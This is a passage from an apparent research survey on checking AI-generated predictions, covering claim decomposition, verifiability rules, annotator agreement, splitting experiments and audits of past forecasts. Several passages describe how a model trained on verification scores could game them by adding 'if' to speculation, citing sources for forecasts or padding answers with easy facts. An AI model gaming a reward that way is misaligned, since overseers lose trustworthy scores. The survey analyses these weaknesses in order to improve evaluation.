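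| Magomere and colleagues | Left out | Probably left out as a hypothetical | Checkable |

Between them, the rules give the plain forecast every possible verdict, although its date and number make it a well-defined, resolvable outcome. Under two of the rules, the verdict can change when the simulator adds a few words, but the words that change it are different for each rule. Other systems would add to the disagreement. Claimify deletes forecasts, while VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim requires a single event or state with enough detail and does not itself restrict when the event happens.

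A condition makes the forecast more informative by telling the owner when to expect the rise, but it does not supply evidence. Under the FactBench rule, the causal link in the café example, "If the café raises its price by 10%, sales will fall by 12%", would count as verifiable. A model assessing its plausibility would probably also approve a fall of 8% or 16%, although the owner would gain money at 8% and lose it at 16%. The word "could" in the gold example weakens the claim further, because the price can stay level without contradicting it. If the condition is never met, later observation will not settle the forecast either.

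The choice of rule also affects how models learn to write. Liu and Wang use the FactBench prompt in training, and in one stage a model earns more reward when a larger share of its claims pass. A model could raise that share by stating better-defined claims or by putting an "if" in front of its speculation.

### Confirming that someone made a prediction

Naming a source opens a larger loophole. To check "Northgate Bank predicts that the wholesale price of coffee will rise by 10% next year", a system searches for the bank's report, finds the sentence and marks the claim as supported. The verdict is correct, but the search has confirmed only the premise claim that the bank published this forecast. The owner wants to know whether coffee will cost more, and the search may have found nothing about harvests, stocks or demand.

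Under the rule of Magomere and colleagues, an extractor leaves out forecasts that have no source, which can have a large effect on a score. Suppose a simulator's answer contains four premise claims, all supported, and six forecasts without a source. The extractor keeps only the premise claims. The score is F1 at K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. With $K = 10$, the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57. Now suppose the simulator finds a published source for each forecast and cites it with "according to". The extractor keeps all ten claims, a search supports all ten, and the score rises to 1.00, even though the simulator has given no argument that the forecasts are right.

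There is still a good reason for the rule. Magomere and colleagues require each extracted claim to follow from the original sentence, and "the bank predicts a rise" doesn't imply that prices will rise. An extractor that dropped the bank would attribute a claim to the writer that the writer didn't make. The report of a forecast can also be useful evidence if the bank's earlier forecasts have been accurate. But a verdict on whether the bank made the forecast shouldn't be treated as a verdict on the forecast itself.

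Ni and colleagues' reasoning about "I believe" suggests a way to avoid this. Someone who acts on "the bank predicts a rise" depends on the rise happening, just as someone who acts on "I believe this drug works" depends on the drug working. When advice relies on a quoted forecast, an extractor for predicted consequences could write one premise claim that the bank made the forecast and a second claim that the rise will happen. The second claim is the resolvable outcome, and it would be marked as the simulator's own assumption and left inconclusive until next year. Evidence of the bank's accuracy would then count towards the probability of the outcome, but finding the bank's report would not.

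### How much counts as checkable

Several studies have measured how many statements count as checkable, using different rules and kinds of text. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sorted statements from 14 existing fact-checking tests. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, sorted statements that 457 people were unsure about and had submitted to an automatic fact-checker.

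| Study | Statements | Who applied the labels | Share that counted as checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | 4,080 sentences from British political television | Volunteers | 42% |
| Ni and colleagues | 816 sentences from speeches by US governors | Two experts | 64% |
| Seo and colleagues | 1,400 statements from 14 fact-checking tests | A language model | 55% |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | 2,473 statements from the public | A language model | 64% directly, and 14% through expert inference |

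These percentages depend heavily on the text. In Seo and colleagues' sample, the same model with the same instructions accepted 94 of 100 statements from one test and only 15 of 100 from another. Seo and colleagues tuned the filter to let through as few bad statements as possible, so it also rejected some good ones, and they warn against reading the figures as the true share of verifiable statements. The British figure has a different bias because it covers only sentences on which a majority of the volunteers agreed, which leaves out many of the difficult ones.

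Forecasts are a small part of this material. Predictions made up 4.4% of the television sentences, or about one in ten of those that counted as claims, and 8.7% of the public's statements concerned the future. Ghafouri and colleagues labelled 21.4% of these statements unverifiable, a class that includes speculative predictions and moral judgments. Even if every statement about the future fell into that class, forecasts would make up only about two-fifths of it. The overall shares are therefore little guide to a consequence simulator's output, which is mostly statements about the future.

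The word "unverifiable" also covers problems with different remedies. Seo and colleagues removed the statement "This is not considered overpopulation", which cannot be checked because nobody can tell what "this" refers to. Its author could fix that in a few words. Exact wording would also improve the café's forecast that "some" regulars will "drift away", but the owner would still have to wait a year to check it. A developer who sees only that 45% of a simulator's claims are unverifiable cannot tell whether to rewrite them or wait.

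A system may still score a statement that has been labelled unverifiable. The fact-checker in Ghafouri and colleagues' study scored every statement from 0 (unsupported or false) to 1 (well supported). Statements labelled unverifiable averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 for those labelled directly verifiable. A user who sees 0.40 could easily take it as a sign that a forecast is probably wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that such tools tell users when evidence cannot settle a claim. However, one language model assigned all the labels, and there was no human annotation to check them against.

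### How far people agree

When people do the labelling, they agree more often than chance would predict, but far from always. Researchers usually report this as kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ni and colleagues' two experts reached a kappa of 0.69 when judging whether sentences in political speeches contained a factual claim, and 0.58 for tweets about COVID. Most of their disagreements were about whether an ambiguous statement was verifiable, and they settled these by discussion.

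Ni and colleagues then used this uncertainty to divide the work between people and a language model. The model answers the question directly, answers it again after separating facts from opinions, and finally judges a debate between arguments for and against. GPT-4 gave the same answer all three times for roughly half of the sentences, and on those it was more accurate than the experts. It was less accurate than the experts on the rest, so a person still needs to review those. Forecasts may well be among them, given how the definitions overlap, but the study does not report forecasts separately.

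Annotators can agree that a claim is checkable and still disagree about whether it is true. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators research 100 claims again from the start. Kappa for the verdicts was 0.619, in a version that treats all four possible verdicts as equally likely by chance ($p_e = 0.25$), which means the two groups gave the same verdict on about 71 claims. They disagreed on the other 29 or so even though those claims had already passed a filter against speculation, so removing forecasts does not remove disagreement.

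Seo and colleagues found still less agreement on disputed statements. From 1,749 statements that had passed the first filter, they selected 344 for which a language model had disagreed with the existing label and given convincing reasons. Pairs of annotators reviewed the reasons and at first agreed on only 52.4% of these deliberately difficult cases. After another round, the researchers classed 159 of the statements as ambiguous and 117 as wrongly labelled, together about 16% of the 1,749. Correcting or removing these statements changed the ranking of the models, and MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth.

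High agreement on labels would not make a forecast more likely to come true. The label "prediction" on the school-funding sentence records only what kind of sentence it is, and would stay the same whether or not later figures showed that funding fell by 5%. A simulator could write forecasts with dates, numbers and named sources that are all labelled checkable and all turn out wrong. To find out how often checkable forecasts are wrong, researchers have to compare old forecasts with later events, which none of these labelling studies does.

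### Checkable in principle and checkable within a budget

A statement can also pass every rule and still be impractical to check. In their survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024) explain that systems for detecting verifiable claims often ignore whether evidence is available, because nobody knows that until someone has searched. A label of "verifiable" therefore usually means that evidence could exist, but a checker may still not find any with reasonable effort.

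Full Fact's categories already take some account of the effort a check requires. The statement "I woke up at 7am today" is about a past event that a phone record or a witness might confirm, but Konstantinovskiy and colleagues exclude it because a claim must be checkable with readily available evidence. Under that rule, the café owner's statement "I sell 200 coffees a day" would probably be uncheckable too, although she could confirm it from her till in a few minutes. Whether a statement is checkable therefore depends on who is checking and what records they can open.

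AVeriTeC gives an idea of how much work a thorough check takes. Its annotators asked an average of 2.6 questions about each claim, looked for answers on the web, and gave a verdict. A different annotator then reached a verdict from the answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, which happened for about a quarter of the claims. About 8% of the claims in the final dataset still carry the verdict "not enough evidence", even though the annotators could follow links in articles by professionals who had already investigated them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that the original fact-check can take a journalist several days.

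Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per statement, with the relevant document and a model's reasoning already in front of them. That is manageable for a single decision, but training requires many more checks. Liang and colleagues used 11,000 comparisons between two shops for each shopping chatbot. If every shop visit had produced a prediction with eleven claims, like the café's, there would be 242,000 claims to check per chatbot. At four minutes each, one person would need about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Language models can check claims faster, but they accepted many unsupported ones in the tests of EAVer and SAFE.

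Some claims about the café are harder to check than others, and the difficulty does not depend simply on whether a claim is about the present or the future. The owner can look up her own sales at once, but to test the elasticity she would have to charge £3.30 for a few weeks, which would cost her up to £10.40 a day if the elasticity is as high as 1.6. Next March's takings will be easy to check in April but cannot be known today, however much she spends. A useful label would record who could check the claim, with what evidence, from what date, and how much time and money the check would take. A judge with an hour to spend could then start with the checks that fit in that hour and might change the decision.

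## Controlled experiments: whether splitting a judgment improves accuracy

Checking the café prediction as eleven separate claims takes longer than judging it as a whole, so an owner with limited time needs to know whether it makes the verdicts more accurate. Researchers test this by having a checker judge the same text once whole and once in parts, then comparing both verdicts with a human label. Splitting has raised accuracy by as much as 26 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 20, and in many experiments it made almost no difference.

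### Early tests

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, showed that the average FActScore, a measure of factuality, depends on how a text is split into claims. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and split the same text in several ways. The number of extracted claims that the original sentences actually made also changed with the method. A prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, produced 20.0 of these per biography, FActScore's own prompt about 32, and Wanner and colleagues' method 42.3. Their method follows Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact is either a property of one thing or a relation between things. They treat a higher count as a sign of better splitting, but the count does not measure whether the verdicts are more accurate.

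*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) compared accuracy with and without splitting, and gives an example of why splitting should help. A sentence in a summary of an interview claimed that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert disagreed only about labour. The summary sentence contains four claims, and a checker that reads it quickly could miss the false one.

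Tang and colleagues tested checkers on about 13,000 claims from ten datasets, each with a document to check it against. They split the claims into parts, usually two to four, and counted a claim as supported only if every part was. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6% and its cost from $107 to $212. Among seven smaller checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Tang and colleagues advised against splitting until it brought a clear gain, but noted that it might still help a system find evidence, which their test supplied in advance.

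### Weak checkers and long texts

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined when splitting helps. They combined three ways of splitting with three checkers, and retrieved evidence for each part from Wikipedia or Google. The table gives balanced accuracy for single claims from WiCE and for ChatGPT answers from the FELM dataset. AlignScore is the weakest of the three checkers.

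| Text | Checker | Whole | Split by VeriScore | Split by WiCE's prompt | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Single claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The table fits this conclusion only loosely, since GPT-4o-mini gained two points with VeriScore's method. It fits better with the idea that splitting helps when a text is hard for the checker. MiniCheck handled single claims well, and all three splitting methods lowered its accuracy on them. It struggled with whole answers, and two of the methods raised its accuracy slightly there.

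Hu and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim. MiniCheck's accuracy on the whole text fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting the text then raised accuracy by up to one point. However, they kept the original labels, which described only the final claim, so part of the fall may come from labels that no longer fitted the text.

A cleaner experiment joined between one and nine labelled statements from Bing Chat's answers and gave each combination a new label. GPT-4o then split each text into a set number of parts. For single-statement texts, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-statement texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of parts was no greater than the number of statements. A long prediction is therefore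 worth splitting, but roughly into its sentences rather than into every fact a model can extract.

### Matched evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues suspected that splitting a claim often fails because each part is given the same evidence. For *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), they collected 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. A language model split these into 1,169 parts. Doctoral students labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the whole claims, except those originally labelled "unverified".

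| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and its correct label | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence and its correct label | 0.627 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and a label that Qwen3-14B predicted | 0.434 |
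| Parts, each with its own evidence and a label that Qwen3-14B predicted | 0.596 |

Supplying both the matched evidence and the correct labels raised macro-F1 by about 0.06, which was statistically significant. Supplying the correct labels with the full evidence did not raise it significantly. The 0.627 score is an upper bound, because in ordinary use nobody has the correct labels before checking. It is also low for a model that already had the right verdict on every part. Either the model combined the verdicts badly, or the truth of a complex claim depends on more than the truth of its parts.

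The predicted labels for the parts were often wrong, with a macro-F1 of 0.569. They still did little harm when people had chosen the evidence for each part, although these results varied more between runs. On two other datasets without matched evidence or labels, splitting made no significant difference on claims about COVID and lowered macro-F1 by 0.067 on claims from many fields.

Akhter and colleagues also recommend checkers that answer "unverified" when in doubt. They base this on a second, smaller model that answered "unverified" for 35% of the parts, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. With matched evidence, the smaller model's labels produced a macro-F1 of 0.584 for whole claims, no better than Qwen3-14B's 0.596, and its results varied by about 0.12 between runs. The recommendation is sensible, but this comparison gives it little support.

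### Large gains on scientific claims

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a preprint about a system that repairs bad splits, reports the largest gains. After a language model splits a sentence, software checks that each part makes one assertion, no name or number is missing, and no part repeats another. It then repairs any faults, calling the model once more if necessary. Tran and colleagues compared whole claims, their own splits and FActScore-style splits on five datasets, using a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as the checker throughout.

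| Dataset | Whole | CREDENCE splits | FActScore-style splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (simple factual claims) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| CovidFact (COVID) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

Tran and colleagues use a claim about the gene variant APOE4 to explain the gain on SciFact. According to the claim, APOE4 increases two harmful processes in neurons and causes one type of neuron to degenerate. The checker accepted the claim when judging it as a whole, although the evidence supported the two increases but not the degeneration. When it judged the three assertions separately, it rejected the third and therefore the whole claim. Here splitting isolated a causal link that existing experiments could settle.

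That explanation probably covers only part of the gain. SciFact contained 64 supported and 124 refuted claims, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, above the 54.1% for whole claims. According to the paper's account of this dataset, the system also rejected a claim if any part failed. That rule produces more rejections, which can raise accuracy on a dataset with about twice as many refuted claims as supported ones, even if the checker is no better at telling them apart. Tran and colleagues also report that conjunctions bundle separate assertions in only 12% of these claims, or about 23 of them, whereas a gain of 25.8 points means about 48 more correct verdicts. A test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims would help separate the two effects. Elsewhere in the paper, Tran and colleagues describe the rejection rule as a majority vote, which would work quite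 differently.

### Why the results differ

Hu and colleagues describe splitting as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for the average part. Let $e_r$ be the chance that poor evidence spoils a single check, and $E$ the combined loss from bad splits and from all the searches for the parts. The change in accuracy is then

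$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

Suppose that $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%. If a weak checker is 70% accurate on whole texts and 85% accurate on parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy by about 6 points, from 66.5% (0.70 × 0.95) to 72.3% (0.85 × 0.85). If a strong checker's accuracy rises only from 88% to 92%, splitting lowers its overall accuracy by about 5 points, from 83.6% to 78.2%. These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms, so the formula is a plausible but untested explanation of the pattern.

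Bad splits were a large part of the problem in their experiments. Some lost a detail or a causal connection. Others left in a vague word such as "this", repeated a fact in several forms, or changed the meaning. FActScore's prompt more often produced too many parts, while VeriScore's more often dropped context. When a language model reviewed FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers for these errors and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% on the whole answers. Tran and colleagues found similar faults in FActScore-style splits. One split dropped the number from "1,000 years", and another turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief.

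Newer systems may make fewer such mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits that found problems in 11, mostly minor. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged across all 120.

Magomere and colleagues trained a model to split claims in the way that best suited a checker, and Tran and colleagues put the gains at up to 6.24 macro-F1 points. Even with these splits, retrieval and checking errors limited the results, and when a part still contained several statements, the checker sometimes accepted it on evidence for only one of them. The best size for a part depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard prompts do not split claims into parts of the size that the tested checkers handle best, and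 describes a small model trained to choose that size. A developer who replaces the checker would therefore need to test the splitting again.

### Combining the verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the splitting. A claim that joins several statements with "and" is true only if all of them are true, so the natural rule is to accept it only if every part passes. Under this rule the checker's mistakes add up. If each check is right with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that $n$ true parts all pass is $p^n$. With eight parts, as many as a checker could confirm in the café example, and checks that are right 95% of the time, this is

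$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

A checker that is wrong about one part in twenty would thus reject a third of the claims whose eight parts are all true. To keep such rejections to 5%, each check would need to be right about 99.4% of the time. Looser rules reject fewer true claims but accept more claims that contain false parts. For the checker that is wrong about one part in twenty, the chances of acceptance are as follows.

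| Rule | All eight parts true | One part false |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must pass | 66.3% | 3.5% |
| At least seven parts must pass | 94.3% | 71.1% |
| A majority (at least five) must pass | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A majority vote is almost useless for finding one false part among eight, because the seven true parts outvote it. Averaging has a similar weakness, since the average share of parts that pass is 95% if all eight are true and about 84% if one is false. An error that may be decisive therefore lowers the score by only about 11 points.

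Real checkers also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a checker passes 95% of true parts but also passes 41.6% of false ones, the rate at which EAVer passed unsupported claims, the strictest rule would accept a claim with one false part about 29% of the time, not 3.5%. Mistakes also may not be independent. If one missing web page makes the checker reject all eight true parts together, all eight will pass more than 66% of the time, but when they fail, a majority vote will also reject the true claim.

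Hu and colleagues' checkers scored each part of a claim from 0 to 1. They accepted the claim if the harmonic mean of these scores, which is the number of parts divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, exceeded 0.5. They avoided using the lowest score because a single checking error could then decide the result. A low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average, but its effect shrinks as the number of parts grows. A claim with two parts scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a harmonic mean of 0.33 and fails, while a claim with seven parts scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 has a harmonic mean of 0.63 and passes. As with F1 at K, a simulator could therefore benefit from adding easy facts.

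Advice can still reach the right conclusion when one of its claims is false. If the café owner had overstated her sales, the price rise would still be profitable, but the strictest rule would reject the whole prediction because one claim is false. A slightly larger elasticity would turn the gain into a loss, but a majority vote would still accept the prediction because the other claims pass. Before combining verdicts, a judge should work out how far each claim could be wrong without changing the decision.

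### Claims without a known answer

These experiments compare the checker's verdict with a correct label, so they use claims about existing facts and exclude many that the evidence had not settled. Akhter and colleagues left out claims labeled "unverified", which made up 31% of their collection. Tran and colleagues discarded about a third of the FEVER test claims for lack of information, and about 44% of those in PubHealth because they were labeled "unproven" or "mixture". Most predicted consequences would belong in these discarded groups when the prediction is made.

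Hu and colleagues' illustration includes a sentence saying, in part, that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on its performance in combat. VeriScore omitted the sentence. FActScore's prompt produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which no longer identifies the aircraft or what the factor affects. Neither output would help someone judge whether the aircraft will succeed.

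The experiments are therefore relevant to how well a checker can judge premise claims and those causal links that past research has already tested, as in the APOE4 example. They do not test whether splitting improves the forecast.

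## Audits of past predictions: how much could be checked afterwards

Planners, companies and intelligence services routinely write predictions, and people base expensive decisions on them. Researchers have gone back to several collections of these predictions to find out what happened. Unlike the splitting experiments, their audits cover claims whose truth nobody knew at the time. Even with hindsight, the auditors could not settle or score between a fifth and just under half of the predictions.

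### Environmental impact statements

An environmental impact statement is a report that predicts how a proposed project will affect its surroundings. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They visited sites, interviewed people and read documents. They could audit 488 of the predictions (56%), and judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate.

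The 383 successes are nearly four-fifths of the predictions that could be audited, but only 44% of all 865. Neither figure is the share that came true, because nobody knows how the other 377 turned out. If all 377 were wrong, the share is 44%, and if all were right, it is 88%. In general, if auditors can check a share $c$ of the predictions and find a share $a$ of those accurate, the share $s$ of all predictions that came true lies within these limits:

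$$ca \;\le\; s \;\le\; ca + (1 - c)$$

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares of correct predictions equals the share that nobody could check. An auditor can narrow it only by assuming something, such as that the unchecked predictions were right as often as the checked ones. That assumption is doubtful here, since people who are unsure may write predictions too vague to check.

Wood and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. Rewording or waiting can often solve the last two, but missing data can be permanent. To check a forecast that a new road will make a street noisier, an auditor needs a noise reading from before construction, which nobody can take afterwards.

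The audit also found six impacts that no statement had predicted. Six is few compared with 865, but the auditors could count only impacts that someone had noticed. Checking a simulator's claims one by one would not reveal a missing consequence, even if it was the most important one.

Some audits focus on a few figures that can be checked against public records. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the forecasts for three coal mines in British Columbia with financial reports and other public documents. The mines lie in the critical habitat of endangered caribou and were approved because their economic benefits were judged to outweigh the harm. They generated only 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast tax revenue.

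Whether errors of that size matter depends on how close the decision was. If an authority had valued a mine's benefits at twice its harm, approval would still have been justified with 59% of the forecast benefits, but not with 34%. Collard and colleagues note that hardly anyone monitors economic forecasts of this kind after approval, even though the data can be public, so a forecast that was never checked may still be checkable.

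### When a vague forecast counts as accurate

An audit can also overstate accuracy by counting vague forecasts as correct. A comparison of 239 forecast impacts from 29 environmental impact statements in the United States with the actual results found few clear errors, but only 30% of the impacts were close to their forecasts without qualification. Almost as many were rated accurate mainly because the forecasts were so vague. Counting both groups together would nearly double the apparent number of good forecasts.

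Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, avoided this by setting aside the many vague statements and keeping only critical predictions that were quantified and testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. Accuracy averaged 33% for impacts that turned out worse than predicted, where someone relying on the forecasts would most have needed them to be good, and 53% for the rest.

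The café example shows how much a vague word can help a forecaster. The simulator predicted that "some" regulars would drift away within a year of the price rise. Suppose the café has 40 regulars, and each has a 5% chance of leaving within the year for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a new job. If they decide independently, the chance that at least $k$ of them leave is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{40}{i}\, 0.05^{\,i}\; 0.95^{\,40-i}$$

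The probability is 87% for at least one regular, 60% for at least two, and 14% for at least four. If "some" can mean one, the forecast will probably come true even if the price has no effect. If it means at least four, a correct forecast would be some evidence that the simulator has predictive skill.

A forecast can include a number and a date and still be vague. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, points out that ambiguous phrasing can make a forecast impossible to judge later, and cites a 1975 prediction that a relay satellite system would handle data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. The prediction does not specify whether one successful test would be enough or whether the system had to work at that speed routinely. An auditor can guard against this by writing down, before looking at the outcome, which results would count against the forecast. If no plausible result would,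 the forecast's success is not evidence of the forecaster's skill.

### What companies promised investors

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it files a long document about its business and plans. For *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such US filings from 2011 to 2025. Three annotators read each filing independently and marked the forward-looking claims. The researchers kept 5,066 passages that at least two annotators had marked. Annotators then sorted 1,000 of these by how directly later evidence could settle them.

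| Tier | Definition | Example | Share of 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly verifiable | States a measurable or observable outcome | The company will launch a named product in a named country by a given quarter | 28.2% |
| Indirectly verifiable | States an intention that later evidence can bear on, without a precise benchmark | The company aims to expand into international markets | 57.1% |
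| Aspirational | Expresses a mission, value or ambition with no clear test | The company strives to revolutionise sustainable living | 14.7% |

Annotators then looked for the outcomes, mostly in the companies' later annual reports. They judged that companies had delivered on 36.9% of the claims, partially delivered on 29.6%, not delivered on 3.1%, and reversed course on 0.7%. The remaining 29.7% were indeterminate because the evidence was insufficient, the deadline had not passed, or the claim could not be assessed.

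There were 147 aspirational claims and 297 indeterminate ones. Even if all the aspirational claims were indeterminate, at least 150 claims that had looked verifiable remained unsettled.

The verdicts also look surprisingly favourable. Of the 703 claims that annotators settled, only 38 (about 5%) had failed. The rules probably explain part of this. Annotators needed sufficient evidence to record a failure, so they marked a claim indeterminate if later reports did not mention it. This is reasonable, since a company may keep a promise and never mention it again. But companies write their own annual reports and have more reason to announce a new market than to remind investors of a plan they dropped, so many broken promises may be among the indeterminate claims.

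Loose wording could also have raised the success rate. A company that aimed to "expand into international markets" might be credited with at least a partial success for opening one small office abroad. Kannan and colleagues also chose filings that contained a letter from the founder or chief executive, which are full of aspirations. The researchers warn that the percentages describe only these claims and do not estimate how often companies in general keep their word.

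The researchers then asked eight language models for verdicts on the same claims. A search program collected passages from later filings and the web, and each model received up to eight passages per claim. The table compares four of the models with the human annotators. Its rows do not add up to 100% because it omits the two rare verdicts and the claims on which a model gave no valid verdict.

| Judge | Delivered | Partially delivered | Indeterminate | Same verdict as the annotators |
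|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 36.9% | 29.6% | 29.7% | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 7.7% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.8% | 24.8% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 17.5% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 46.6% | 2.0% | 18.1% |

These are the best and worst scores of the eight, with two in between. A program that always answered "delivered" would have matched the annotators on 36.9% of claims, so the best model beat it by only seven points, and two models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled almost the same share of claims "delivered" as the annotators did, but it agreed with them on barely a third of individual claims, so a developer who compared only the totals would have thought it an excellent judge.

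Part of the gap comes from the search rather than the models' judgment. Excluding invalid responses, each of the eight models is missing 135 verdicts, presumably because the search found no passages for those claims. The scores count every missing verdict as a disagreement. On the claims they did judge, seven of the eight models agreed with the annotators between 44% and 52% of the time. Most of the models were also small or older, and three ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might do better. The human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. The agreement figures that Kannan and colleagues publish cover where the claims begin and end and what they are about, not the verdicts.

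The models found it harder still to pick the claims out of whole filings. For every model, fewer than 18% of the passages it extracted matched a claim the annotators had marked, and some of those matches were poor. One human-marked claim included targets of 35% for store-level profit margins and $2,900 for sales per square foot. GPT-6 Luna's version left out both targets and kept a statement that sales per square foot "may fluctuate", which could hardly turn out to be wrong. The scoring rule still counted this as a match because enough of the words overlapped.

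### Intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts have little control over the events they forecast, unlike companies, which can often make their own promises come true. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports on the Middle East and Africa by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit, covering about six years. The analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely", but the finished reports left the numbers out. Two outside experts then determined which predicted events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both examined.

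The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of these forecasts, 372 had no probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to translate into a number. Another 381 had a probability but no clear outcome, usually because the event was loosely defined and the evidence was mixed. That left 1,562 forecasts that could be scored, or 67% of the unconditional forecasts and 40% of all judgments.

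| The 1,562 scorable forecasts as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecasts with a number | 1,943 | 80% |
| All unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 67% |
| All forecasts, including those of the form "if X happens, Y is likely" | About 2,900 | 54% |
| All judgments, including explanations of past and current events | 3,881 | 40% |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The study left out the conditional forecasts, which are the closest in form to a consequence simulator's predictions.

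Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of the forecasts, having dropped 48 for unrelated reasons. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The analysts scored 0.074, whereas giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were therefore very accurate. Their main fault was giving probabilities that were too cautious.

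The researchers also tested whether leaving out the unclear cases had made this result look too good. The score rose to 0.090 when they treated unclear outcomes as partly true, and to 0.097 when they gave the forecasts without numbers a probability of 50%. Both scores are still good, but the tests are mild, because a forecast of 90% scores only 0.16 if its outcome counts as half true, far below the 0.81 for a clear failure. The result holds if the vague forecasts were middling, but the tests can't show that those forecasts were any good.

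In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 more forecasts from intelligence reports. This time they had to translate words such as "likely" into numbers themselves. They could code 2,013 forecasts (56%), and those again matched events well. They could not code the other 1,609, which they attribute to imprecise language. When they gave each of these a probability of 50%, the full set still did much better than guessing. But a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens, so this test doesn't show whether the uncodable forecasts pointed in the right direction.

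It is possible to score vague forecasts by asking readers what they mean. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, did this with 14 published documents, including two declassified American intelligence estimates. Their method has four steps:

1. A researcher lists the predicted events, staying close to the original wording and leaving out conditional forecasts.
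2. Several readers of the document write down the probability they think it gives to each event, whatever they believe themselves.
3. Other raters, who see neither the document nor the probabilities, investigate whether each event happened.
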